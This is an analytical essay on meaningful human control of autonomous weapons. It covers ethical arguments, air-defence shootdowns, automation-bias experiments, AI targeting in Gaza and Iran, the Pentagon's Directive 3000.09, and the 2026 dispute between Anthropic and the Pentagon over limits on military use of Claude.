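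Joint responsibility is a good answer to the worry that so many people contribute to a death that none of them is responsible for it. It doesn't solve the problem of the machine that has been reliable for ten years, because if none of the ten people involved could have foreseen the bombing, considering them together doesn't change that.

Restricting the machine is the more promising approach. The ICRC points out that if a system keeps learning after it has been tested, the tests no longer show how it will function. Miller would allow some learning systems if, among other things, they could not update themselves during a mission. A commander could then find out how the weapon worked and fairly be held responsible for the decision to use it.

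The responsibility argument therefore mainly supports having a commander who understands the weapon and a weapon predictable enough to understand. It doesn't require anyone to approve each killing. Sparrow thinks human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but expects the speed of combat to push humans out of the decision.

Miller thinks a responsible commander is not enough, and rejects weapons that humans cannot override after activating them. Miller's main reason is that only humans can act on moral principles, not that there would be nobody to blame. Miller also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One reason, which the ICRC mentions, is that constant communication may not be feasible underwater.

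Unlike the dignity argument, the responsibility argument extends easily to attacks on objects. Sparrow writes about deaths, but if a machine wrongly destroys a village's grain store, the villagers also have a claim to know who was responsible. This is a reason to put somebody in charge of such attacks, but not to have a person approve each one.

### The freedom not to fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because the man looked less like a fascist than like a fellow creature. The political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses this and similar stories in a book on the morality of war. Shany and Shereshevsky take these stories to show what an army would lose if it handed such decisions to machines.

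The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, so a human about to fire can hold back out of mercy or even on a whim. Shany and Shereshevsky draw two conclusions from this.

One argument is that soldiers often use less force than the law allows, whereas machines might always use the maximum against every lawful target. A war could then become far more destructive even if no one broke the law.

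The other argument concerns dignity, though in a different sense from weighing a life. People need to feel that their lives are not predetermined, and Shany and Shereshevsky think this matters most when someone is about to die. While a human is in control, the attacker can still refuse to kill, so the person under attack can still hope to survive.

The claim about restraint is stronger than the claim about hope, which would also apply to artillery, because a soldier under shellfire can't hope for mercy from an incoming shell either. However, a commander can exercise some restraint in advance, for example by setting a weapon to attack only vehicles driving towards the front.

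During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers. No commander would have thought to exempt such a man in advance. This kind of mercy responds to something nobody planned for, so only someone who is watching can show it. That is also the best reply to the objection that the commander already had a chance to refuse before launch.

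The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has the most serious objection. Anyone who counts the enemies whom soldiers spare must also count the civilians whom soldiers deliberately kill, because a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also free to murder a prisoner. Such killings are not rare. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites a 2006 US Army survey from the Iraq War and calls the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted to, or saw and did not report, "staggering".

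Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they value the choice itself, rather than how often people have chosen kindly. This reply is weak by itself, because the choice seems much less valuable if people mostly use it badly. They also concede that other considerations could outweigh their argument, particularly if machines greatly reduced the suffering in war.

A better reply is that a supervisor who can only cancel attacks can spare a lawful target but can't use that power to add an unlawful one. An army can therefore keep the part of Orwell's freedom that allows mercy without giving the supervisor a new way to commit atrocities. This limit isn't a complete safeguard, since whoever sets the target description could still choose a criminal one, and a supervisor could cancel an attack out of spite towards the troops it was meant to protect.

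Shany and Shereshevsky accept that an autonomous weapon programmed to sometimes hold back from lawful attacks would weaken their argument about restraint. But they see few signs that any state plans to build one, and they note that its mercy would itself be preprogrammed.

The refusal argument, that a human can choose to spare a lawful target, supports having a person in the loop or on the loop who watches the attack and can stop it. That person must be able to see what is happening, because people are unlikely to feel pity for a target they see only as a dot on a map. They also need enough time to react and permission to refuse. If they would be punished for sparing a lawful target, they may be afraid to stop the attack.

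An attack on an unoccupied object usually involves nobody whom a human could spare, unless people depend on the object. For example, a human might decide to leave a bridge standing, even if it is a lawful target, because it carries a village's only road to a hospital.

### How much involvement the arguments support

The arguments give different results for the four test cases. The table assumes that each argument is sound and uses the weaker versions of the dignity and right-reasons arguments, in which a human can consider a group or supply reasons in advance.

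| Case | Dignity | Right reasons | Responsibility | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: air defence | Passes | Passes | Passes if the crew and commander understand the system | Passes |
| B: tank-hunting munition | Fails unless the commander had those particular crews in mind | Depends on what the commander knows about the area | Passes if the commander understands the munition | Fails, because nobody can call it back |
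| C: people by profile | Fails unless the commander had a particular group in mind | Depends on what the commander knows about the area | Passes if the commander understands the system | Fails unless someone is watching and can stop it |
| D: 20-second approval | Fails if the operator has no time to weigh the life | Depends on what the operator knows | Depends on whether the operator has real authority | Passes if the operator can see enough and is free to refuse |

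The responsibility argument is the least demanding overall. It would allow a weapon to find and attack people on its own if the commander understood the weapon and could fairly be held responsible for the attack. Only the dignity argument and the strict version of the argument about reasons support requiring a human to approve every killing. The refusal argument supports requiring that a human be able to intervene, but it does not support requiring separate approval for each target.

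Case D shows that human involvement can be enough for refusal but not for dignity. An operator with 20 seconds per person might notice that a man is carrying a child and reject the strike, yet still not weigh the lives of the other 179 people who appear on the screen in the same hour, as dignity would require.

Case A passes easily because its targets are missiles. A munition that hunted uncrewed vehicles instead of tanks would also pass easily. The arguments from dignity, right reasons and refusal would provide few grounds for objecting to it if nobody were nearby. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets is stronger than critics admit, at least in some restricted settings. Attacks on uncrewed machines far from civilians are probably the clearest example.

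Using an autonomous weapon against an object requires good evidence that no one is inside. In 2003, a Patriot system, built to stop missiles among other threats, shot down two coalition aircraft with pilots aboard. The ICRC concluded in 2018 that concerns about dignity, agency and responsibility might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might also limit those that target objects, depending on the danger to human life.

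These differences affect what people regard as a minimum. A government convinced only by the responsibility argument could accept an informed commander as the minimum and still think it desirable for someone to look at each target. A government convinced by the strict version of the dignity argument would see looking at each target as a duty to the person being attacked, and would want a rule requiring it. The right-reasons and refusal arguments are harder to turn into such a rule, because their defenders accept that saving enough lives could outweigh them.

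## Whether a human in the loop makes killing more ethical

Requiring a person to approve each strike saves lives if the person catches the machine's mistakes, but leads to more deaths if the person is slower than the machine or makes worse decisions. Which is more likely depends on how well machines can follow the laws of war and what people actually do when they must approve or reject a target proposed by a machine. There is little evidence about machines' compliance, but rather more about human reviewers.

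### The argument that strict control can cost lives

From the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. His reasons mostly concern human weaknesses. A frightened soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot at once, because waiting could be fatal. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its programmers could make it wait until the man draws a weapon. It also wouldn't be angry about friends who died the day before, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person could.

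If Arkin is right, a rule that keeps humans in charge could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly kill five civilians a year and robots would kill two. Anyone who insisted on using soldiers would need a reason that outweighed three additional deaths a year.

Crootof treats the existing legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as a minimum that any definition of meaningful human control must meet. States may add to these rules but may not give them up in exchange for more control. The rules and human control usually don't conflict, because a commander with more control over a weapon can take more precautions. But if a definition puts control first and increases the risk to soldiers and civilians, Crootof thinks states must reject it outright.

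Crootof gives the example of a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber appears to offer more human control because the pilot can look and turn back. But the munition keeps the attacker's own troops further from danger, and its accuracy lets the commander use less explosive force, which makes civilian deaths less likely. Choosing the bomber for the sake of control could therefore leave both sides worse off.

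The pilot may also have less control than the example suggests. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof describes a planned F-16 attack on a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Other people have already approved the target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended a GPS-guided bomb. The pilot flies to the right area and presses a switch when the computer prompts it, typically without seeing the compound. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or do any legal analysis, so other people exercise most of the human judgement in the attack.

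However, Crootof's example is better evidence for the benefits of precision than for those of autonomy, because a person has usually chosen where a precision-guided munition will land. The example shows that putting a human closer to the target doesn't always help, but not that a weapon would be equally accurate if it chose the target itself. Crootof writes only that autonomous weapons "promise" a further gain.

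The floor is also harder to apply when the safety of soldiers conflicts with the safety of civilians. A ship's crew that spends another minute identifying an aircraft increases the risk to itself but reduces the risk of shooting down an airliner. Crootof does not explain how to weigh these risks.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that ICRAC's conditions, which include full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack, would outlaw many ordinary weapons. People have fought without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and no one could call back a stone after throwing it. Only some modern weapons let the attacker redirect them or abort the attack in flight.

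This is a good objection to the word "full", but the age of a practice does not make it ethical. Armies also used catapults to hurl stones into besieged towns, which the rule of distinction would now often forbid. And a catapult could miss, but it could not pick a different target. A commander who sends out a weapon that searches for targets may also not know which target it will pick, so it may be reasonable to expect the commander to know more about the area than a catapult crew had to.

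### Why better compliance is still a promise

No published study seems to have compared how often autonomous weapons and soldiers attack the wrong people in similar situations in real combat, so Arkin's claim remains a prediction. AI has improved enormously since he made it, so it would be rash to assume that he will be proved wrong, but this improvement is not yet evidence that autonomous weapons would act lawfully in combat.

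Official claims about a weapon's performance may also be wrong. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot air defence system fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, reports that official statistics credited the Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds launched at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those launched at Israel. A report for a congressional committee put the figure below 9%. Part of the difference came from counting any Patriot missile that exploded near a Scud as a success, whether or not it destroyed the Scud. It will be even harder to establish whether the people a weapon killed were lawful targets than whether one missile hit another.

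Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on casualties. Someone who believes that a machine violates people's dignity by selecting them as targets can accept Arkin's prediction and still object. But they then have to decide how many additional deaths they would accept to avoid that wrong. If they would accept none, their objection makes no difference in the cases where Arkin is right, and if they would accept many, they owe an explanation to the people who would die.

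An army could also have a machine propose targets and a person check them. If the person and the machine tended to make different mistakes, the two together could do better than either alone. This is probably the best practical argument for a human in the loop, but it depends on the person catching the machine's mistakes.

### Air defence crews in 1988 and 2003

Two of the best-documented failures involve air defence systems. Armed forces have upgraded these systems many times since, but the two cases show different ways a crew and a machine can fail together.

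On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark, after its captain decided not to engage the approaching aircraft. US commanders in the region had since received more freedom to shoot. The Vincennes's captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on the ship's radar, believing that an Iranian fighter was heading for the ship.

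The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. A senior officer who could have checked the display did not. Aegis had made this mistake easier by automatically giving the airliner a new track number. The old number now belonged to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier, and the captain didn't know about the change.

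In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) go further and say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but that the crew rejected this. That seems to overstate what Aegis did. According to Bode and Watts, the Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and left this to human judgement. But Aegis had the correct altitude and the crew got it wrong, so the case gives some support to Arkin, who cited it as an example of people fitting new information into a story they already believe.

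The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data as the Vincennes and held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane, so the case doesn't show that humans should have been out of the loop. An automatic system would have done better than the Vincennes's crew only if its designers had given it a reliable way to recognise airliners.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not reply to the system's electronic request to identify itself, and the crew trusted the system and fired. Another battery later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery. In April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen and made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory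 called unacceptable.

A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire at the Tornado. The Army had known the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but after 1991 it had become so confident in the system's automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience. In that mode, operators had only a few seconds to veto an attack.

A Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The panel still called the system a "substantial success" because it had shot down at least eight Iraqi missiles, according to MIT Technology Review. After the shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for years, observed that this took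 the Patriot "out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The new rules probably protected friendly pilots, but they left troops on the ground more exposed to missiles.

In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people. According to Iran, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried to get authorisation from a superior and couldn't get through. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The human in the loop knew little about the other aircraft in the area and could not reach anyone who knew more.

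### How practice can lower the standard

Bode and Watts think air defence systems have done damage beyond the shootdowns. They catalogued 28 of these systems, and at least 89 armed forces use systems of this general type. Several short-range ones can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. As machines took over more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. They now have little to do most of the time, but they have to understand a complicated system and correct it within seconds when it goes wrong.

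The political scientist Ingvild Bode argues that accepting a few seconds of human supervision as enough has become a norm, meaning a shared sense of what is appropriate. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) explains that militaries shaped what seemed normal by designing these weapons, training people to use them and operating them, without any government announcing the standard. According to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*, public debate has mostly ignored this norm and has occasionally endorsed it, without examining what kind of control it involves. Diplomats in Geneva could therefore agree on demanding wording while their armed forces continued to accept much weaker control.

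Horowitz and Scharre's definition shows how this can happen, because they based it on weapons already in use. If those weapons gradually leave less for humans to do, a definition based on them will gradually require less human involvement.

The norm may be weaker than Bode and Watts suggest, for two reasons. First, people may accept six seconds of supervision only because the usual target is a missile, and if so, we can infer little about what they would accept for a weapon that targets soldiers. Second, the United States tightened control of the Patriot after 2003. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical, and point out that nobody responded to the failures by asking whether adding more automation was a good idea. They may be right, but because nobody has stated the norm, it is hard to tell whether people think this level of supervision is acceptable or regret it as a compromise.

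Bode and Watts propose a treaty that requires the people who operate a weapon to understand how it selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the machine's conclusions and abort the attack. They say that rigorous training is necessary but will not be enough, because even good crews struggle with these systems under pressure.

### Experiments on people who receive machine advice

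Shootdowns are rare and chaotic, so they can't show how often people defer to machines. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured this in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so its results are partly dated.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. They answered, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still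 being tested.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they switched depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. With other factors held constant, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate both the technology and their understanding of it.

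These percentages show how much people relied on the AI, rather than how often it misled them, because the advice they switched to was sometimes right.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer.

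In these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably much too high. If it were accurate, commanders should worry at least as much about reviewers rejecting correct advice as about reviewers following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which gives about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which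 the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. For a similar reason, the rates of following wrong advice may be somewhat too low.

The difference between the cadets and the public is still encouraging, and military training may explain part of it. However, the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. They were also students answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, rather than tired officers making decisions during a war.

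The experiment also differs from real target review in that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, which probably makes people look more independent. An officer reviewing a machine's target list sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate opinion. Armies could copy the experiment by asking reviewers to judge the evidence before showing them the machine's conclusion.

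More reliable machines may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good proposals in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Human review of AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

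The Israeli military replied that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds for each review were "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they say the military's use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The public evidence doesn't establish how long reviews usually took, because officers may not have carried out the independent examination that the rules required, and those who spoke to journalists may not have been typical.

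If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came before anyone looked at a particular name. A commander who accepts targets at 80% confidence instead of 95% will probably approve many more mistaken strikes than any single reviewer could. Requiring a person to approve each target would not affect the choice of confidence threshold.

The United States used similar technology in its war against Iran in 2026. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets, reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets quickly. In earlier use by an Army corps, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq War that had needed more than 2,000. These figures show that AI makes targeting faster and lets fewer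 people do it, but they don't include the most useful number, which is how many wrong targets the human reviewers caught.

At a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026) warned that human control can become nominal when AI systems recommend targets, even though humans formally have the final say. Bode recommends giving reviewers other sources of data to check the machine's output against, and a way to challenge it. Reviewers should also be able to report problems to the people who designed and tested the system, and armies should record those concerns so others in the chain of command learn about them.

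Checking against other data is probably the most valuable of these recommendations, because a reviewer who has only the machine's data will tend to be misled by the same things. A reviewer who can call someone near the house or look at last week's drone footage might notice something the machine missed.

### One thousand proposed targets

The number of lives a human reviewer saves depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are mistakes, and the reviewer catches 30 of the mistakes. If each mistaken strike would kill two civilians, the reviewer saves 60 lives, but the 70 mistakes the reviewer misses still kill 140 civilians.

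The number of mistakes caught doesn't prove that the reviewer used any judgement. Someone who rejected 30% of the proposals at random would also catch about 30 mistakes, along with about 270 lawful targets. Mistakes would make up 10% of the strikes with or without this review. A reviewer who rejected the same 30 mistakes but only nine lawful targets would reduce the share of mistaken strikes to about 7.3%.

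Reviewing also takes time. Suppose some of the lawful targets are rocket launchers, and a few fire while the strikes on them await approval, killing people whom an immediate strike would have saved. The table shows the number of lives saved by the review minus the number lost to the delay.

| Mistakes caught | No deaths from delay | 20 deaths from delay | 100 deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
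| 5 of 100 | 10 saved | 10 lost | 90 lost |
| 30 of 100 | 60 saved | 40 saved | 40 lost |
| 80 of 100 | 160 saved | 140 saved | 60 saved |

A reviewer who catches 30 mistakes does more good than harm as long as the delay kills fewer than 60 people. If the reviewer catches only five, the approval is close to nominal. The army can say that a human approved every strike, but 190 of the 200 civilians die even if the delay kills no one.

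The harm caused by delay varies enormously. Delay can be fatal to a ship under missile attack, but waiting a day before striking a house that has stood in the same place for years may do no harm, so there is little excuse for a quick review of that strike.

Careful review need not cause long delays if there are enough reviewers. At 20 seconds per target, one person could review the 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes per target, the review would take 167 hours of work, which 21 people could finish in one eight-hour day. An army that has cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 could presumably assign 21 people to review.

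The case for having a human approve every proposal weakens as machines improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were mistakes, a reviewer who still caught 30% of them would save six lives, which would no longer justify a delay that killed 20 people. The benefit would be even smaller if the machine's reliability made the reviewer less attentive. On casualties alone, Arkin would then be right to want the human out of the loop, though someone who objected on grounds of dignity might disagree.

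However, the comparison changes if the machine also leads the army to attack more targets. At the original error rate, 5,000 proposals would result in 350 mistaken strikes if a reviewer caught 30% of the mistakes, while 1,000 proposals with no reviewer would result in 100. A human in the loop can therefore reduce the proportion of mistakes while the number of civilians killed rises.

All these results depend on the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, which armies could measure. Airport security services insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check, and record how many the screeners notice. An army could likewise mix proposals it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' lists, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them. If reviewers approved nearly all of these, their approval of real targets would probably be nominal too.

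## Standards above the law adopted without a treaty

An army could start testing its reviewers in this way without waiting for a treaty. Governments can set stricter policies for their own forces, suppliers can refuse to sell technology for some uses, and national leaders can promise each other restraint. Each of these happened in 2026, but none of the examples looks very secure.

### The Pentagon's directive

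The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The directive allows weapons to operate without a person approving each target, since it explains how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The human judgement it requires can come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to use the weapon. The weapon must then keep to the time and area the commander intended, or else break off the attack or ask an operator for further input.

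Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, ran the Pentagon office that handles approval requests when the current version of the directive came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Most of what the directive adds to the law concerns how officials approve a weapon, not what a human does during an attack. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces start using it. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

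Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Another covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Of the four test cases, the air defence system (A) would therefore be exempt, while the tank-hunting munition (B) and the weapon that selects people by profile (C) would need review. Case D, in which an operator has 20 seconds to approve each person, would probably be exempt because the operator formally selects every target. If the software only proposed names and was not part of a weapon, the directive wouldn't apply to it. The strictest checks apply to weapons that can fire without human approval, and a weapon whose operator gives only nominal approval can avoid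 them.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. The second complaint is only partly right, because the senior officials must decide for each weapon they review. But the directive states no test for them to apply, and it does not require them to review exempt weapons.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver removes the main check on whether a weapon meets the general requirement of appropriate human judgement, though the requirement still applies. A legislative provision in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons. The public would not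 necessarily learn of the waivers.

### Plans to rewrite it

The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and called for annual reviews after that. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published an update, although it may have issued one without making it public.

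The memorandum leaves it unclear whether the new standard will be lower. Trump complains in it that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", which could be a reason to cut back the senior reviews. But the memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to weapons, they would need something close to a human on the loop, which the 2023 directive does not always require.

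Congress could make the standard harder to change by writing it into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process legal requirements. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets.

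These requirements are more specific than anything in the directive's general policy, and a president couldn't remove them by memorandum. However, the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The office that would test whether the weapons worked as expected faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would win final passage.

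### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

The British Ministry of Defence's overall policy uses the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", but explains it in terms closer to the Pentagon's, as control through "context-appropriate human involvement". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a British military publication from November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight" of AI.

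This standard seems less demanding than Lord Astor's promise in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control. Appropriate involvement might mean switching on a ship's defences during a missile attack at sea, or watching each strike in a town. That flexibility is sensible, but the ministry itself judges what the context requires, so it would be hard to show that it had broken its own policy.

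### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, began supplying US defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the military used the model.

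In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

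Anthropic's chief executive published the company's reasons two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that using them would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons couldn't be relied on to show the judgement of professional soldiers.

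Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He did not argue that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong in itself. Anthropic's limit therefore set a minimum level of human involvement for today's technology, which the company might remove as the technology and safeguards improved. It also allowed the military to use Claude to propose targets for a person to approve, as in case D.

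The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule it out.

Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and wrote that decisions about how to fight wars belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appointed.

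A serious objection to company limits is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that blocks a use for good reasons today might block another for bad reasons later. Amodei agreed that the government, not companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether refusing to sell something for a particular use is itself a military decision. Usually it isn't, because the military can buy from someone else, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. But if the armed forces depended on one supplier in the middle of a war, a refusal would be much closer to a veto.

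Hegseth also said many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. In January he had ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. A company that accepts this clause without exceptions leaves the military bound only by the law and by the Pentagon's own policies. Since the US government does not think the law requires human control as such, the clause would allow a fully autonomous attack that otherwise complied with the law.

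### Two courts, two results

When Anthropic refused, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under procurement law. The government had first relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already in use, but later backed away from it. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal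 was likely.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

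On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Even the California ruling gave suppliers only limited protection. The court noted that nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. On this view, a company may refuse some uses and criticise the government without being punished for its speech, but it has no right to keep the contract.

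Trump's June memorandum made refusal more costly. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military relies on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That reading goes slightly beyond the text, because a contractual limit like Anthropic's doesn't let the company block the system. Still, a supplier that wanted government business would probably avoid such limits rather than risk losing its contracts.

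### What Washington and Beijing said

In November 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026).

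The two governments also described the talks differently. Trump said both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Neither version settles much about weapons. The commander in case B, who chose the area and the type of target, is "involved" in the attack, and so is the operator in case D. Crootof's three imaginary states could all have endorsed "under human control", even though it sounds stricter.

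The talks may still be useful. Axios reported that the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents after an earlier summit in September. If an autonomous vessel fired on a ship in the South China Sea, each side could at least ask the other whether someone had ordered the attack.

### How firm these commitments are

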